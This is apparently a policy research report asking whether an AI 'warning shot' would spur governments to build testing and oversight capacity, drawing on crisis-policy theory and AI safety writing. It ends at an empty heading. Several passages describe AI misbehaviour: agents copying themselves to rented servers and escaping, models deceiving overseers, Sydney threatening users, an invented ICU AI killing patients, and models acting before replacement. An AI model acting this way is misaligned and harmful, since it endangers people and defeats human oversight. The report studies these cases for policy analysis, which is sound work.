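# Whether an AI warning shot would trigger rapid government capacity building

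## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI is advancing faster than most governments can follow. Several have set up small teams to test the strongest models. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues of how the US government would find experts in an AI emergency, describes the US teams as often small and overextended, with most of the relevant expertise outside government. Many people in AI policy expect this to change after a "warning shot". A warning shot is an AI accident, attack or escape that is bad enough to alarm people but mild enough to leave time for a response. They think the alarm would give governments the money, authority and will they now lack.

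At least one AI company head holds this expectation, according to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He told the magazine Noema, for *AI Has Entered the 'Loss of Control' Transition*, that the executive expects no government intervention before a Chernobyl-scale disaster and considers that the best case, because the alternative is no intervention at all. The activist Holly Elmore wrote *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* to argue against the expectation after often hearing people on her own side say "we just have to hope for warning shots".

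When governments should build capacity depends partly on whether a warning shot would trigger rapid building. If an incident will reliably bring the means to deal with the next one, waiting is sensible because it saves money and avoids preparing for the wrong thing. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the resulting preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. If an incident will not bring those means, or will bring them too late, governments have to build beforehand, on evidence that many officials still find speculative. Winter and Bullock (2026) take this view in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to hold off on heavy regulation while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate,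 because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years. Building early wastes some tax money if the capacity turns out to be unnecessary, but a government that waits may discover during an emergency that it should have built earlier.

### What the terms mean

The phrase "warning shot" entered the AI safety literature with a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano, according to AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*. In its broad sense, it covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, including an escape attempt that engineers catch before it does harm, while a narrower sense is limited to disasters, something like mass death. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term for an AI emergency that makes the world much more aware of the risks. All of these definitions require a reaction, so a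 study of how people react to warning shots would exclude the events from which nobody learned anything. This report therefore defines a warning shot as an AI event that reveals a serious danger to the public or to officials while there is still time to respond, whether or not anyone does.

Some events are too big to serve as warning shots. Extinction would leave nobody to respond, and a smaller catastrophe can take up the time needed for a response. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a severe pandemic, started with AI help, that leaves society fully occupied with the damage while hardly slowing work on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Other events are too small, such as a laboratory test in which a model deceives its overseers and only specialists read the write-up. The 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by hundreds of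 OpenAI agents falls between these extremes. It drew mass attention, as the Federation of American Scientists recalls in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

Government capacity means the staff, money, legal powers, technical access and working routines that let a government judge AI risks and act on them. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish it from a "capability", which is one function that a state can perform on one target, such as containing a model already in use. Capacity is the set of resources behind all such functions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, groups what the US government needs by purpose: detecting and analysing risks, adapting policy in proportion to them, and containing incidents. Capacity building means creating or expanding these resources. Competence comes later, when a body does its assigned job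 reliably and audits, tests or results show that it does.

Attention and legal action are easy to mistake for capacity. Attention includes news coverage, summits and hearings, while legal action includes executive orders, statutes and appropriations. Both may lead to capacity, but a senator can hold a hearing within a week and a president can sign an order in an afternoon without adding any government engineers who can test a frontier model.

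Such engineers already work at government bodies in the US and Britain. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluates American and foreign models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, develops standards and briefs policymakers. The department founded it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025, then CAISSI in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls the centre the government's primary hub for understanding advanced AI but says it has the budget of a small pilot project. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its purpose is to keep the government from being surprised by sudden advances in AI.

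Lag is the time from an event to a given stage of the response, which may be weeks for a first appropriation and years for competence. "Short timelines" is the view that AI able to transform society, or to automate AI research itself, will arrive within a few years.

### The case for expecting a rapid response

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a very bold version of the claim in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the US government will seem inactive and then suddenly mobilize. Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading AI companies will more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort, which will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He bases this on the US response to Covid-19 in the spring of 2020. In late February, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to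 Broadway shows. Within a few weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. Aschenbrenner emphasizes that the government did respond, and on an enormous scale, though he concedes that the response was "late, crude, blunt" and expects the same of the response to AI.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) gave reasons to expect something similar. He objected to what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. AI had done little harm, yet it had already prompted a presidential executive order, an international summit and congressional hearings. He also expected capabilities to grow visibly over years, which would give regulators time to study failures and tighten the rules as evidence accumulated.

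*Warning shots* (2026), from the newsletter The Real AI, bases its case on politicians' self-interest. Politicians could delay responding to most past disasters, it argues, because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and once they understand this they should treat it as they would a possible war. The newsletter goes further than the usual claim by concluding that no catastrophe is necessary, since smaller incidents and deliberate campaigns can get people to pay attention. The US government has also responded quickly before. According to *Warning Shots: Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959.

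In its strongest form, the claim depends on governments being rich, frightened and able to buy in bulk what they failed to prepare. They would not have to be wise or quick, because a clumsy effort with a trillion dollars might well achieve more than a careful one with fifteen million.

But these examples are mostly about money and law. Much of the COVID money went to households and firms through payment systems that the state and the banks already had, so nobody had to assemble a new corps of specialists first. The Manhattan Project did assemble one, but by Aschenbrenner's own account it started slowly. Einstein's letter went to the president in 1939. An advisory committee formed but did little, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and the committee then spent further months ignoring a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale effort began in December 1941, about two years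 after the warning, when a world war was already under way. Matthew Barnett was predicting regulation, and he worried more about its quality than about whether it would come. His lead example was President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Five steps

For a warning shot to produce capacity that is of any use, five things have to happen:

1. The event comes early enough to leave time for a response.
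2. People read it as a sign of a wider danger, and not as one company's blunder or one criminal's crime.
3. Money and legal authority follow.
4. The money and authority turn into competent staff and working routines.
5. All of this happens before AI outruns what those staff can judge or restrain.

If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent figure is only illustrative. This method can mislead, because any claim can be made to look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, and because several incidents would give the sequence several chances to succeed. The calculation also leaves out a tension among the steps. A large, terrifying event does more to change minds and secure funding than a small one, but it is also more likely to come from a more capable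 system, and therefore later, when less time remains.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. That leaves time to react but makes the event easier to misread. They suggest that after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, AI companies might say the danger had always been bad actors and press for permission to build better pandemic defences faster. Evidence about the timing of warnings is thin and consists largely of arguments and models, though the incidents of 2026 show that some public failures come before a catastrophe. Evidence about how people interpret them is better. Surveys and forecasts record what people conclude from AI incidents and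 what they expect governments to do, and election results show whether voters reward politicians for preparing for disasters or only for cleaning up after them.

Money and authority are the easiest part to check because budgets, statutes and orders are public and dated. Records from earlier crises and from 2026 can settle much of this part, but they can also make a response look more successful than it was.

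Suppose that one March an AI agent at a logistics firm copies itself to rented servers and, over a weekend, knocks out ambulance dispatch in three states. Eleven people die. By June Congress has voted $400 million for a new federal office with the power to inspect any frontier developer and 250 technical posts to fill. The engineers the office wants earn far more than it can pay, and those who do apply wait months for a security clearance or turn out to own shares in the companies they would inspect. The director borrows people from CAISI, which leaves fewer people there to test models. The secure computers don't arrive until winter, and until then the office relies on test results that the developers send in. A year after the deaths, the office has published a strategy and has ninety employees, of whom fourteen can run an evaluation. When a second agent escapes in May, the duty officer can't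 tell who has the authority to make a cloud company switch off the servers, and the lawyers take four days to find out.

In the invented case, the response looked swift and generous, and until June it was. The obstacles it met after June also exist in practice. O'Brien and colleagues found that days matter in a crisis while federal hiring typically takes months, and that slow clearances and conflict-of-interest rules delay even the fast routes for bringing in outside experts. Partial success may also be worth little. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a range of crisis scenarios. Some scenarios involving loss of control over an AI system required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. One gap, such as the missing authority in the invented case, could then defeat the whole response. Their own small team assigned the ratings,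 and they treat the results as tentative, but the structure they describe seems right.

The evidence on whether money has made an organisation competent comes from its hiring figures, audits and performance under stress, often many years after the law that founded it. For American agencies, one useful source is the high-risk list published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The list names the federal programmes most exposed to mismanagement or most in need of transformation. The Department of Homeland Security, created in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, is the obvious large case to examine.

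The remaining step is that the new body must become competent before AI advances beyond its control. If an incident in 2027 is followed by a four-year lag, the body is competent in 2031, which is soon enough if transformative AI arrives in 2040 but too late if it arrives in 2029. Assessing this step therefore requires comparing the lags of real agencies with forecasts of AI progress, on which Mengesha and colleagues note that experts disagree by orders of magnitude. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the hardest case, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. It argues that governments may need years to put laws, institutions and physical protections in place, so those that wait until such systems exist will have started too late. It also proposes using AI inside government to speed up policy work. That might shorten the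 lag considerably, but a government would have to learn to do it safely before the emergency began.

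## Theories of how a crisis changes policy

Political scientists have studied how disasters change policy for more than fifty years. Most of their work concerns how a problem reaches the agenda and why legislators act on it, which helps to predict whether an AI incident would bring money and legal authority. They have paid less attention to implementation, which here would include hiring engineers. Boin and Otten (1996), in *Beyond the Crisis Window for Reform*, remarked that scholars often treat crises as chances to start reforms but know little about how a crisis affects carrying them out. Predictions about competence have to come mostly from a separate, more pessimistic literature on how politicians design agencies.

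### Why drafted proposals win

The usual starting point is John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based on interviews about health and transport with people in and around the US government. Kingdon built on the older "garbage can" model of organisations. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding often exist independently of each other and combine unpredictably.

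Kingdon described three streams that shape what governments act on. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to believe they must address, often because of a dramatic event or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists circulate and revise proposals, sometimes for years, and those that survive tend to look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people in charge. The politics stream includes the national mood, elections, changes of administration and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three streams. This is usually a policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for a person who has put time and reputation into a proposal and is waiting for a problem to attach it to.

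An AI incident would add to the problem stream and might change the national mood, but someone would still have to draft a bill. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before policymakers want it. They add that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone has used them.

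Governments can also adopt a proposal that doesn't fit the problem well. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's servers and Congress wants to act within the month. If a costed plan for enlarging CAISI is ready, including pay scales and hiring powers, Congress may fund it. If the only finished bill subsidises domestic chip factories, its sponsors will present it as the answer to the escape and may well get it passed. On Kingdon's account, a large appropriation after an incident is therefore quite plausible, but it might not pay for people who can test a model.

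Kingdon's account of how policy windows close is more discouraging. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners that draws on his book, a window closes when the crisis passes, key people leave, no single alternative emerges, or the problem seems to have been fixed. Passing a law makes a problem seem fixed. If the new office then discovers that it can't match private salaries, it will need a second law after the first has closed the window. The first bill should therefore include everything the office will need to become competent.

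DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as an explanation of policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. It is good at explaining afterwards why a particular bill passed, but it is weaker at prediction. An analyst who identifies policy windows mainly by the laws passed during them will overestimate how often windows lead to laws, because that method misses the occasions when people were frightened and no law passed.

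### Which disasters changed policy

One way around this is to start with disasters and see whether laws followed. The political scientist Thomas Birkland did this for four kinds of event, and his definition of a focusing event is narrower than the everyday sense of "disaster". The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the harm must fall mainly on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at about the same time, so officials and industry can't settle on an explanation before their critics hear the news. By this definition, an escape attempt that an AI company discovers in its own logs and discloses three months later is a weak focusing event, even if the details are alarming, and a slow accumulation of bad test results doesn't qualify.

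Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and finds that the severity of the damage didn't explain why some led to more policy change than others. Scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and safer building. Hurricanes had no comparable group behind them, and Congress mostly talked about relief for the victims. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade over liability for spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Environmental groups were organised and knew what they wanted, and the industry could hardly dispute photographs of oiled seabirds. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, by contrast, supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised and disagreed about what had happened. Opponents saw a near-catastrophe,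 while supporters pointed out that the containment had held.

Organised advocates thus tie the event to a policy failure, keep discussing it after media coverage fades, and supply draft policy, none of which the event can do by itself. A later encyclopedia article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, warns that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy domains. AI looks more like nuclear power than like hurricanes. It has committed safety advocates and rich companies with their own lobbyists, and they could easily disagree over whether a contained incident shows danger or shows that the safeguards worked.

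*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) was a much broader test, following 85 countries over eight years. Having more natural disasters, or worse ones as measured by deaths, economic losses and people affected, was not generally associated with improvements in policies for reducing disaster risk, after adjusting for income, the type of hazard and how good the policies were to begin with. This doesn't rule out that a few disasters changed policy a great deal. Floods and storms are also familiar, whereas the first lethal AI accident would be new. Still, the study is the largest of these comparisons, and it is evidence against expecting a worse incident to produce a proportionately better response.

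### How long a window lasts

Theorists agree that policy windows are short, but they seldom say how long they last. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave the best-known description of how attention fades. In his "issue-attention cycle", a problem first exists without much public notice, though some experts are already alarmed. A dramatic event then causes public alarm, along with great confidence that the government can solve the problem. People gradually realise that solving it would be expensive and would take benefits away from some people, often millions. They become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though more than it had before the cycle began. Downs said that the length of the stages varies with the issue, and he gave no durations.

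He thought the cycle most likely when a problem hurts only a minority, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting enough to hold the public's interest. An AI accident that hurts a few thousand people, caused by products that hundreds of millions use, would meet the first two conditions. The third would depend on whether more accidents followed.

Downs argued that institutions created at the height of concern almost always persist and often do some good after attention has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for President Johnson's War on Poverty, which he described as still running successful programmes on far less money than it would take to reduce poverty decisively. But a successor agency replaced the office in 1975, and Congress abolished the successor in 1981. Some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for young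 children, continued elsewhere.

Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, describe a similar pattern over longer periods. For long stretches, a small circle of specialists and interested parties runs a policy with little public attention, and the policy changes very little because every push for change provokes resistance (negative feedback). Then a new problem or a crisis draws in outsiders, each change makes the next one easier (positive feedback), and governments create and abolish programmes quickly. They cite Medicare, which Congress created in 1965, as a programme that did not arrive by small steps. On this account, years without serious AI legislation would be poor evidence that none is coming. However, the new arrangement also becomes stable, so a badly designed agency might stay badly designed for a long time.

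For *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) used the official manual of the US government to code every founding, replacement and abolition of a federal organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, 2,071 events in all. They compared these with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of the twelve policy areas they could match, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four it peaked in the decade after, and in social welfare it peaked before public concern did.

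This supports the claim that public alarm leads governments to build organisations. It is little help in estimating how long a window lasts, because the data are grouped by decade, so a response within six weeks can look the same as one after nine years. The study acknowledges that using decades also makes the link to public opinion tentative. It counts organisations rather than their staff or results, so an office that existed mainly in name counted as much as one that worked.

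The same data show that governments tend to later change what they build in a hurry. The New Deal created many new bodies dealing with commerce and labour in the 1930s. In the 1940s, 76 per cent of the events in that area were replacements of one organisation by another, up from 38 per cent in the decade before. Peters and Hogwood give several reasons for such replacements, including changed priorities and problems that have gone away. They also argue that governments inevitably make mistakes when they do a great deal in a short time, and have to fix them later. In the areas where they could compare, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after a peak than before it.

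Downs seems to have been right that a surge leaves something behind, though often not the original institution. For AI, this means that a poorly designed body may well be redesigned, but perhaps not until the following decade.

### Blame, meaning and what officials learn

*Conclusions: the politics of crisis exploitation* (Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, 2008) examines the fight over how to interpret a crisis, whereas Kingdon and Downs mostly treat the event as given. A crisis upsets people's understanding of the world, and rival groups offer their own accounts of what caused it, how serious it is and who is to blame. The group whose account prevails has a large say in what happens next.

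Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform*, distinguish two kinds of account of what caused a crisis. Officials in power usually prefer to blame something outside the system, such as bad luck, a foreign enemy or a careless subordinate, because this protects them and makes reform look unnecessary. Their critics say the crisis is a symptom of something wrong with the system itself. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, AI companies give the first kind of account when they blame a pathogen attack on bad actors. Blaming the attackers justifies policing and sanctions, but only the critics' account gives much reason to build a body that can inspect models. Boin and 't Hart think incumbents are more likely to lose the argument near the end of an electoral term, when the press is already hostile, or when people vividly remember a similar failure. A long crisis is harder for anyone to control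 than a short one.

They also say flatly that research doesn't confirm the belief that crises bring reform. Crises are neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, though they can prepare the way for it. To explain why only some crises lead to reform, they sketch three routes by which it can happen.

In the most orderly of these theories, policy changes through learning, as politicians let experts establish what went wrong and then act on the findings. The Dutch did this after the North Sea flood of 1953 and built an enormous system of sea defences. They had advantages that an AI regulator would lack, including a national water authority that had employed engineers since 1798 and a sea that behaved much the same in 1960 as in 1953. Even so, the last large barrier did not open until 1997.

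In another version, leaders exploit the crisis to push through something they, or others, had long wanted. Boin and 't Hart cite Germany's turn against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when the coalition defending nuclear energy collapsed. The case fits Kingdon's theory well, because an earlier German government had already legislated a phase-out in 2002. But Germany was deciding to close reactors, and closing something down takes far fewer new experts than learning to judge whether it is safe. For the same reason, a government might quickly order an AI model offline while still being unable to evaluate the next one.

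Boin and 't Hart consider the remaining route the most likely after Covid-19. Politicians trying to escape blame promise reforms without a clear plan for carrying them out, and the results range from long planning exercises to botched initiatives, with a few real changes. This judgement covers only one crisis, and they offer the three routes as ideas for others to test. Still, the incentive is easy to recognise, because during a crisis, seeming to do nothing becomes riskier for politicians than responding poorly. A minister who announces a new office may also have left before anyone can check whether it works.

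Hurried reform has another drawback, which Boin and 't Hart call over-learning. Officials draw firm conclusions from a single case and design reforms for a repeat of it. For example, a government body founded after an AI agent copied itself to rented servers might become very good at tracing such servers but have no staff who understand biological weapons.

### Agencies that are weak by design

Terry Moe's work gives reasons to expect capacity building to go badly even if the money comes and politicians mean well. *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (Moe, 1989) argues that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," meaning that nobody who helps design an agency has effectiveness as their main aim. An agency's structure determines who will win later disputes, so interest groups and politicians fight over structure as they fight over policy.

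*The Politics of Structural Choice* (1990) identifies two main pressures that make agencies less effective. The first is political uncertainty. The groups that create an agency know their opponents may control it after the next election, so they protect it with detailed procedures, fixed deadlines and limits on what its managers can decide. These restrictions constrain a hostile successor, but they also constrain a friendly and capable director. The second pressure is compromise. Supporters rarely have the votes to pass a bill alone, so they need votes from opponents, who want to slow down an agency they can't block. In exchange, opponents ask for split authority, extra layers of review and openings for lawsuits.

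The US workplace safety system shows the result. In 1970 Congress gave rule-making and inspection to the Labor Department, put research in a separate institute under the health department, and set up an independent commission to hear employers' appeals. Each part had supporters, but nobody designing the system purely to work well would have chosen this arrangement. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of how regulators are organised, including how closely they answer to politicians, concludes that structure also affects performance.

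Amy Zegart extended the argument to national security in her 1999 book *Flawed by Design*. Outside interest groups are weaker there and Congress has less reason to get involved, so the main contestants are the president and existing departments. When the US government set up the Central Intelligence Agency in 1947, the military services, the State Department and the FBI all had their own intelligence work to protect. They accepted a central agency that would coordinate them but lacked the power to make them cooperate. Zegart's cases are closer than Moe's to the situation after a warning shot, because the agency's founders clearly remembered Pearl Harbor and still created a weak coordinator. An AI body could face both kinds of opposition, from companies that don't want inspectors and from departments that don't want a rival. The bargaining over the Homeland Security Act followed the September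 11 attacks, a shock comparable in size to Pearl Harbor.

Moe and Zegart explain weak agency design better than they explain success. In their theory, every participant has reasons to cripple the agency, which doesn't by itself explain why some American agencies become good at their jobs. Their evidence is also mainly detailed histories of a few agencies, all American. A government with a secure parliamentary majority can set up an agency with fewer concessions, though a later majority can dismantle it just as easily.

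### Where the theories disagree

Kingdon, Downs and Birkland all imply that governments benefit from preparing for a crisis, and Moe's work is consistent with this. They differ on how good the resulting capacity would be.

Birkland's and Moe's accounts conflict partly over what organised advocates do. In Birkland's cases, advocates turn a disaster into legislation, whereas in Moe's they fill the legislation with protective rules while their opponents add obstacles. Both can be true of the same statute. AI now has strong organisations on each side, so a law might pass after an incident but create an agency that can barely function.

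How fast a government should act is harder to settle, because learning as Boin and 't Hart describe it requires calm and time, and Kingdon's policy window allows for neither. A government may lose its chance to act if it waits for a proper inquiry, but it may build capacity for the wrong danger if it acts at once. It can partly avoid this problem by doing much of the analysis before the incident and using the inquiry to correct it, though only for dangers somebody has already thought of.

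Panic could make an agency's design better or worse. Moe's argument is about bargaining, and a severe crisis changes the terms. Boin and 't Hart observe that power tends to shift to the leaders in office and that some of the usual checks on large decisions loosen temporarily. Opponents who would normally demand a split agency or an appeals board might not dare to ask in the week after a massacre. A bill passed in three weeks could then contain fewer such compromises than one passed in three years. This is the best theoretical case for optimism about a warning shot, and histories of weak agencies don't refute it. But the bargaining can resume later, over budgets, appointments and rules, when the public has stopped watching. Boin and 't Hart note that leaders who force a reform through may antagonise people they have to work with long afterwards. An AI testing body would depend on such people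 more than most agencies do, since the companies own the models and employ most of the experts.

Peters and Hogwood's counts are consistent with both views, because a replaced agency might have been weakened by its original design or merely out of date. The theories suggest, though, that founding an agency provokes more conflict than enlarging one. Founding an agency opens every question about its structure at once, and everyone with something to lose can fight over the answers. Extra money for an existing team such as CAISI or UK AISI raises fewer of these questions, and the team already has managers who know whom to hire. If the same bill also gave that team the power to compel companies to hand over their models, most of the fight Moe describes would return.

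## Arguments and models about AI warning shots in particular

Much of the debate about AI warning shots takes place on blogs and forums, among people who already think advanced AI could kill everyone. They usually judge a government's response by whether it would stop or slow dangerous AI. That is a much higher standard than hiring competent staff, so only some of their pessimism applies to capacity building.

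### COVID-19 as a practice run

In early 2021, Nate Soares was advising people in the effective altruism movement to treat biological risk as practice for AI risk. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. He argued that if advocates couldn't then persuade governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, they shouldn't expect governments to coordinate on AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) reported that advocates had achieved approximately nothing and that the US government was still funding the research.

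Soares chose a case that should have been easy for governments, since few scientists do this work, public money often pays for it, and no large industry depends on it. AI companies, by contrast, have enormous profits at stake, and the argument that their products could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone who expects governments to handle AI well after a disaster therefore has to explain what will have changed. Soares had some sympathy for the idea that sensible advisers will be more senior by then, but he doubted that such advisers have much effect.

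Critics replied that COVID-19 is a single case, and that governments can do one thing well and fail at another that looks easier. The US government left risky virus research alone, for example, but it also ran Operation Warp Speed, its crash programme for vaccines. The critics pointed to the repair of the Y2K bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. These efforts succeeded, but governments acted largely before a disaster in each case, so they are better evidence for preparing early than for waiting.

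A defender of Soares answered that he had never claimed governments always fail. Soares thinks AI is harder than anything governments have managed so far, so advocates would have to get a government to do better than it ever has, and COVID-19 was probably the best test anyone would get of whether they could. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the argument less relevant to capacity building, because doubling the staff of a testing centre is no harder than fixing Y2K, even though halting superintelligence worldwide may well be.

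The fate of pandemic funding counts against the warning-shot claim more directly than the survival of gain-of-function research does. About a year after the pandemic began, President Biden's Build Back Better plan included about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness. Congress had dropped that money by the time the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, although smaller sums got through elsewhere. One observer attributed this to supporters of preparedness having enough friends in the administration to get the money onto the agenda, but not enough public backing to protect it from competing demands.

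Policy on that research did eventually change. In August 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, *If Anyone Builds It* noted that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding the research, though with little or no global coordination.

Another reply is that a pandemic is the wrong comparison. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the public has nobody in particular to punish for a virus, whereas an AI disaster would have a company behind it, probably one that politicians already like to attack. No deaths were conclusively linked to the accident at Three Mile Island, yet by lc's account the rules that followed made new American reactors too expensive to build. After an AI disaster on the scale of COVID-19, lc expected a response like the one to September 11, which would include a war in the wrong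 country but also a new department and far larger intelligence budgets.

The point about blame is persuasive, but mostly as a reason to expect punishment and restrictions. One commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* said that legislators find it easier to pass rules that limit growth than to spend public money, because voters notice spending more. If so, an AI disaster would produce legal restrictions more readily than government capacity. Another commenter expected Congress to distribute safety funding by criteria that make sense to Congress, and feared that new rules might accidentally outlaw useful safety work.

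Others doubted that anyone could establish blame quickly. One wrote that if a nuclear warhead went off in a city, experts might spend a year disagreeing about whether an AI, a human hacker or a thief was responsible, and by then the disaster would no longer be news. lc did not think such a disaster was likely, because an AI able to cause one could probably kill everyone.

### Whether anyone would recognise a warning

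In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and doubts that people would agree they had been warned. The essay's example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft search chatbot that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Some people saw Sydney as evidence that AI systems would try to manipulate humans, while others saw a minor bug, and Microsoft patched it. Users made memes and songs about Sydney, and few people were surprised when similar personas turned up in later models.

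Gwern argues that an AI too weak to do harm will look incompetent when it tries. Adults find it funny when a small child threatens to kill someone because they know how children nearly always turn out, but nobody knows this about AI. Gwern compares the reaction to these failed attempts to the "normalization of deviance" that precedes many industrial accidents, in which workers notice a fault, see nothing bad follow, and conclude that the fault is harmless. Investigators later discover a long series of near misses that everyone had become used to. Gwern says that people who promise to worry about AI deception after a warning shot have promised only to worry once something convinces them.

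Officials could escape this circle by writing down in advance which events would count and how they would respond to each. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends making such predictions and commitments because people who decide beforehand are less prone to panic and motivated reasoning.

Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives an example of how an informal commitment can fail. She recalls that AI safety researchers once agreed that deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims, would be a reason to shut everything down. When an Anthropic experiment produced something like it, the researchers argued over whether it was what they had meant. By the time they finished, she says, the public had become used to chatbots that lie. The agreement was not binding and did not specify exactly what would count,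 so a government with a written trigger might do better.

Elmore also expects confusion after deadly events. She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some are asking whether the patients should have been kept alive. She concludes that a warning works only on people who already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly, and know what to do next.

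Her main example of success is her own response to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She had already thought a great deal about language and machines, and within months she had left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. This is one person's story, and the hospital scenario is invented. But the conditions she describes resemble Kingdon's, except that she adds a prepared public to his prepared proposal.

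Some readers accepted most of this but thought Elmore underrated how unevenly opportunities come. They suggested keeping finished proposals in reserve, protecting credibility until people are ready to listen, and building relationships for later instead of pressing for change now. She agreed with these suggestions but objects to people skipping the slow work of persuasion because they expect a disaster to make it unnecessary.

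Inside a government, the prepared audience would be a team that can examine the model and read the logs. In Elmore's scenario, such a team might find the common cause within days. Without one, ministers would depend on the company that sold the system. Barnett and Scher list how to create this ability in governments and AI companies as an open research question. A government needs some capacity before it can understand a warning well enough to know what more to build.

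ChatGPT is a partial counterexample to this pessimism. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, treats its release as a kind of early warning shot, after which several governments set up AI safety institutes. They did so without any deaths to prompt them, and few of the officials involved had spent years preparing. One reason may be that ChatGPT alarmed people by working well, and an impressive new ability is harder to laugh at than the clumsy failures in Gwern's argument.

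Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different difficulty, which is that even if everyone recognised the warning, investigators might not be able to find its cause. In 1967 a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the next seven attempts to land on the moon succeeded. If Anyone Builds It contrasts these engineers with AI developers, who respond to strange behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. If that remains true, a new investigation board could have money, lawyers and full access to a model and still be unable to explain an accident.

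They do think a shock can be useful to people who are ready for it. After September 11, members of the US government who already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein used the attacks as a reason to invade Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted a ban. The example supports their point, but it also shows that a government's response can be badly suited to the event that prompted it.

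*Preparing for a warning shot* is more optimistic that useful warnings will occur. Developers now retrain and replace models frequently, so a model with its own aims might make a desperate attempt to achieve them before it is replaced. Early writers on AI risk often imagined a single system that would instead hide its aims until it could win. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one could more easily overestimate its abilities and fail in public. Officials find it much easier to justify responding to such a failure than acting on a forecast. The post argues for preparing because officials could plausibly respond well or badly.

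### Grading possible warnings

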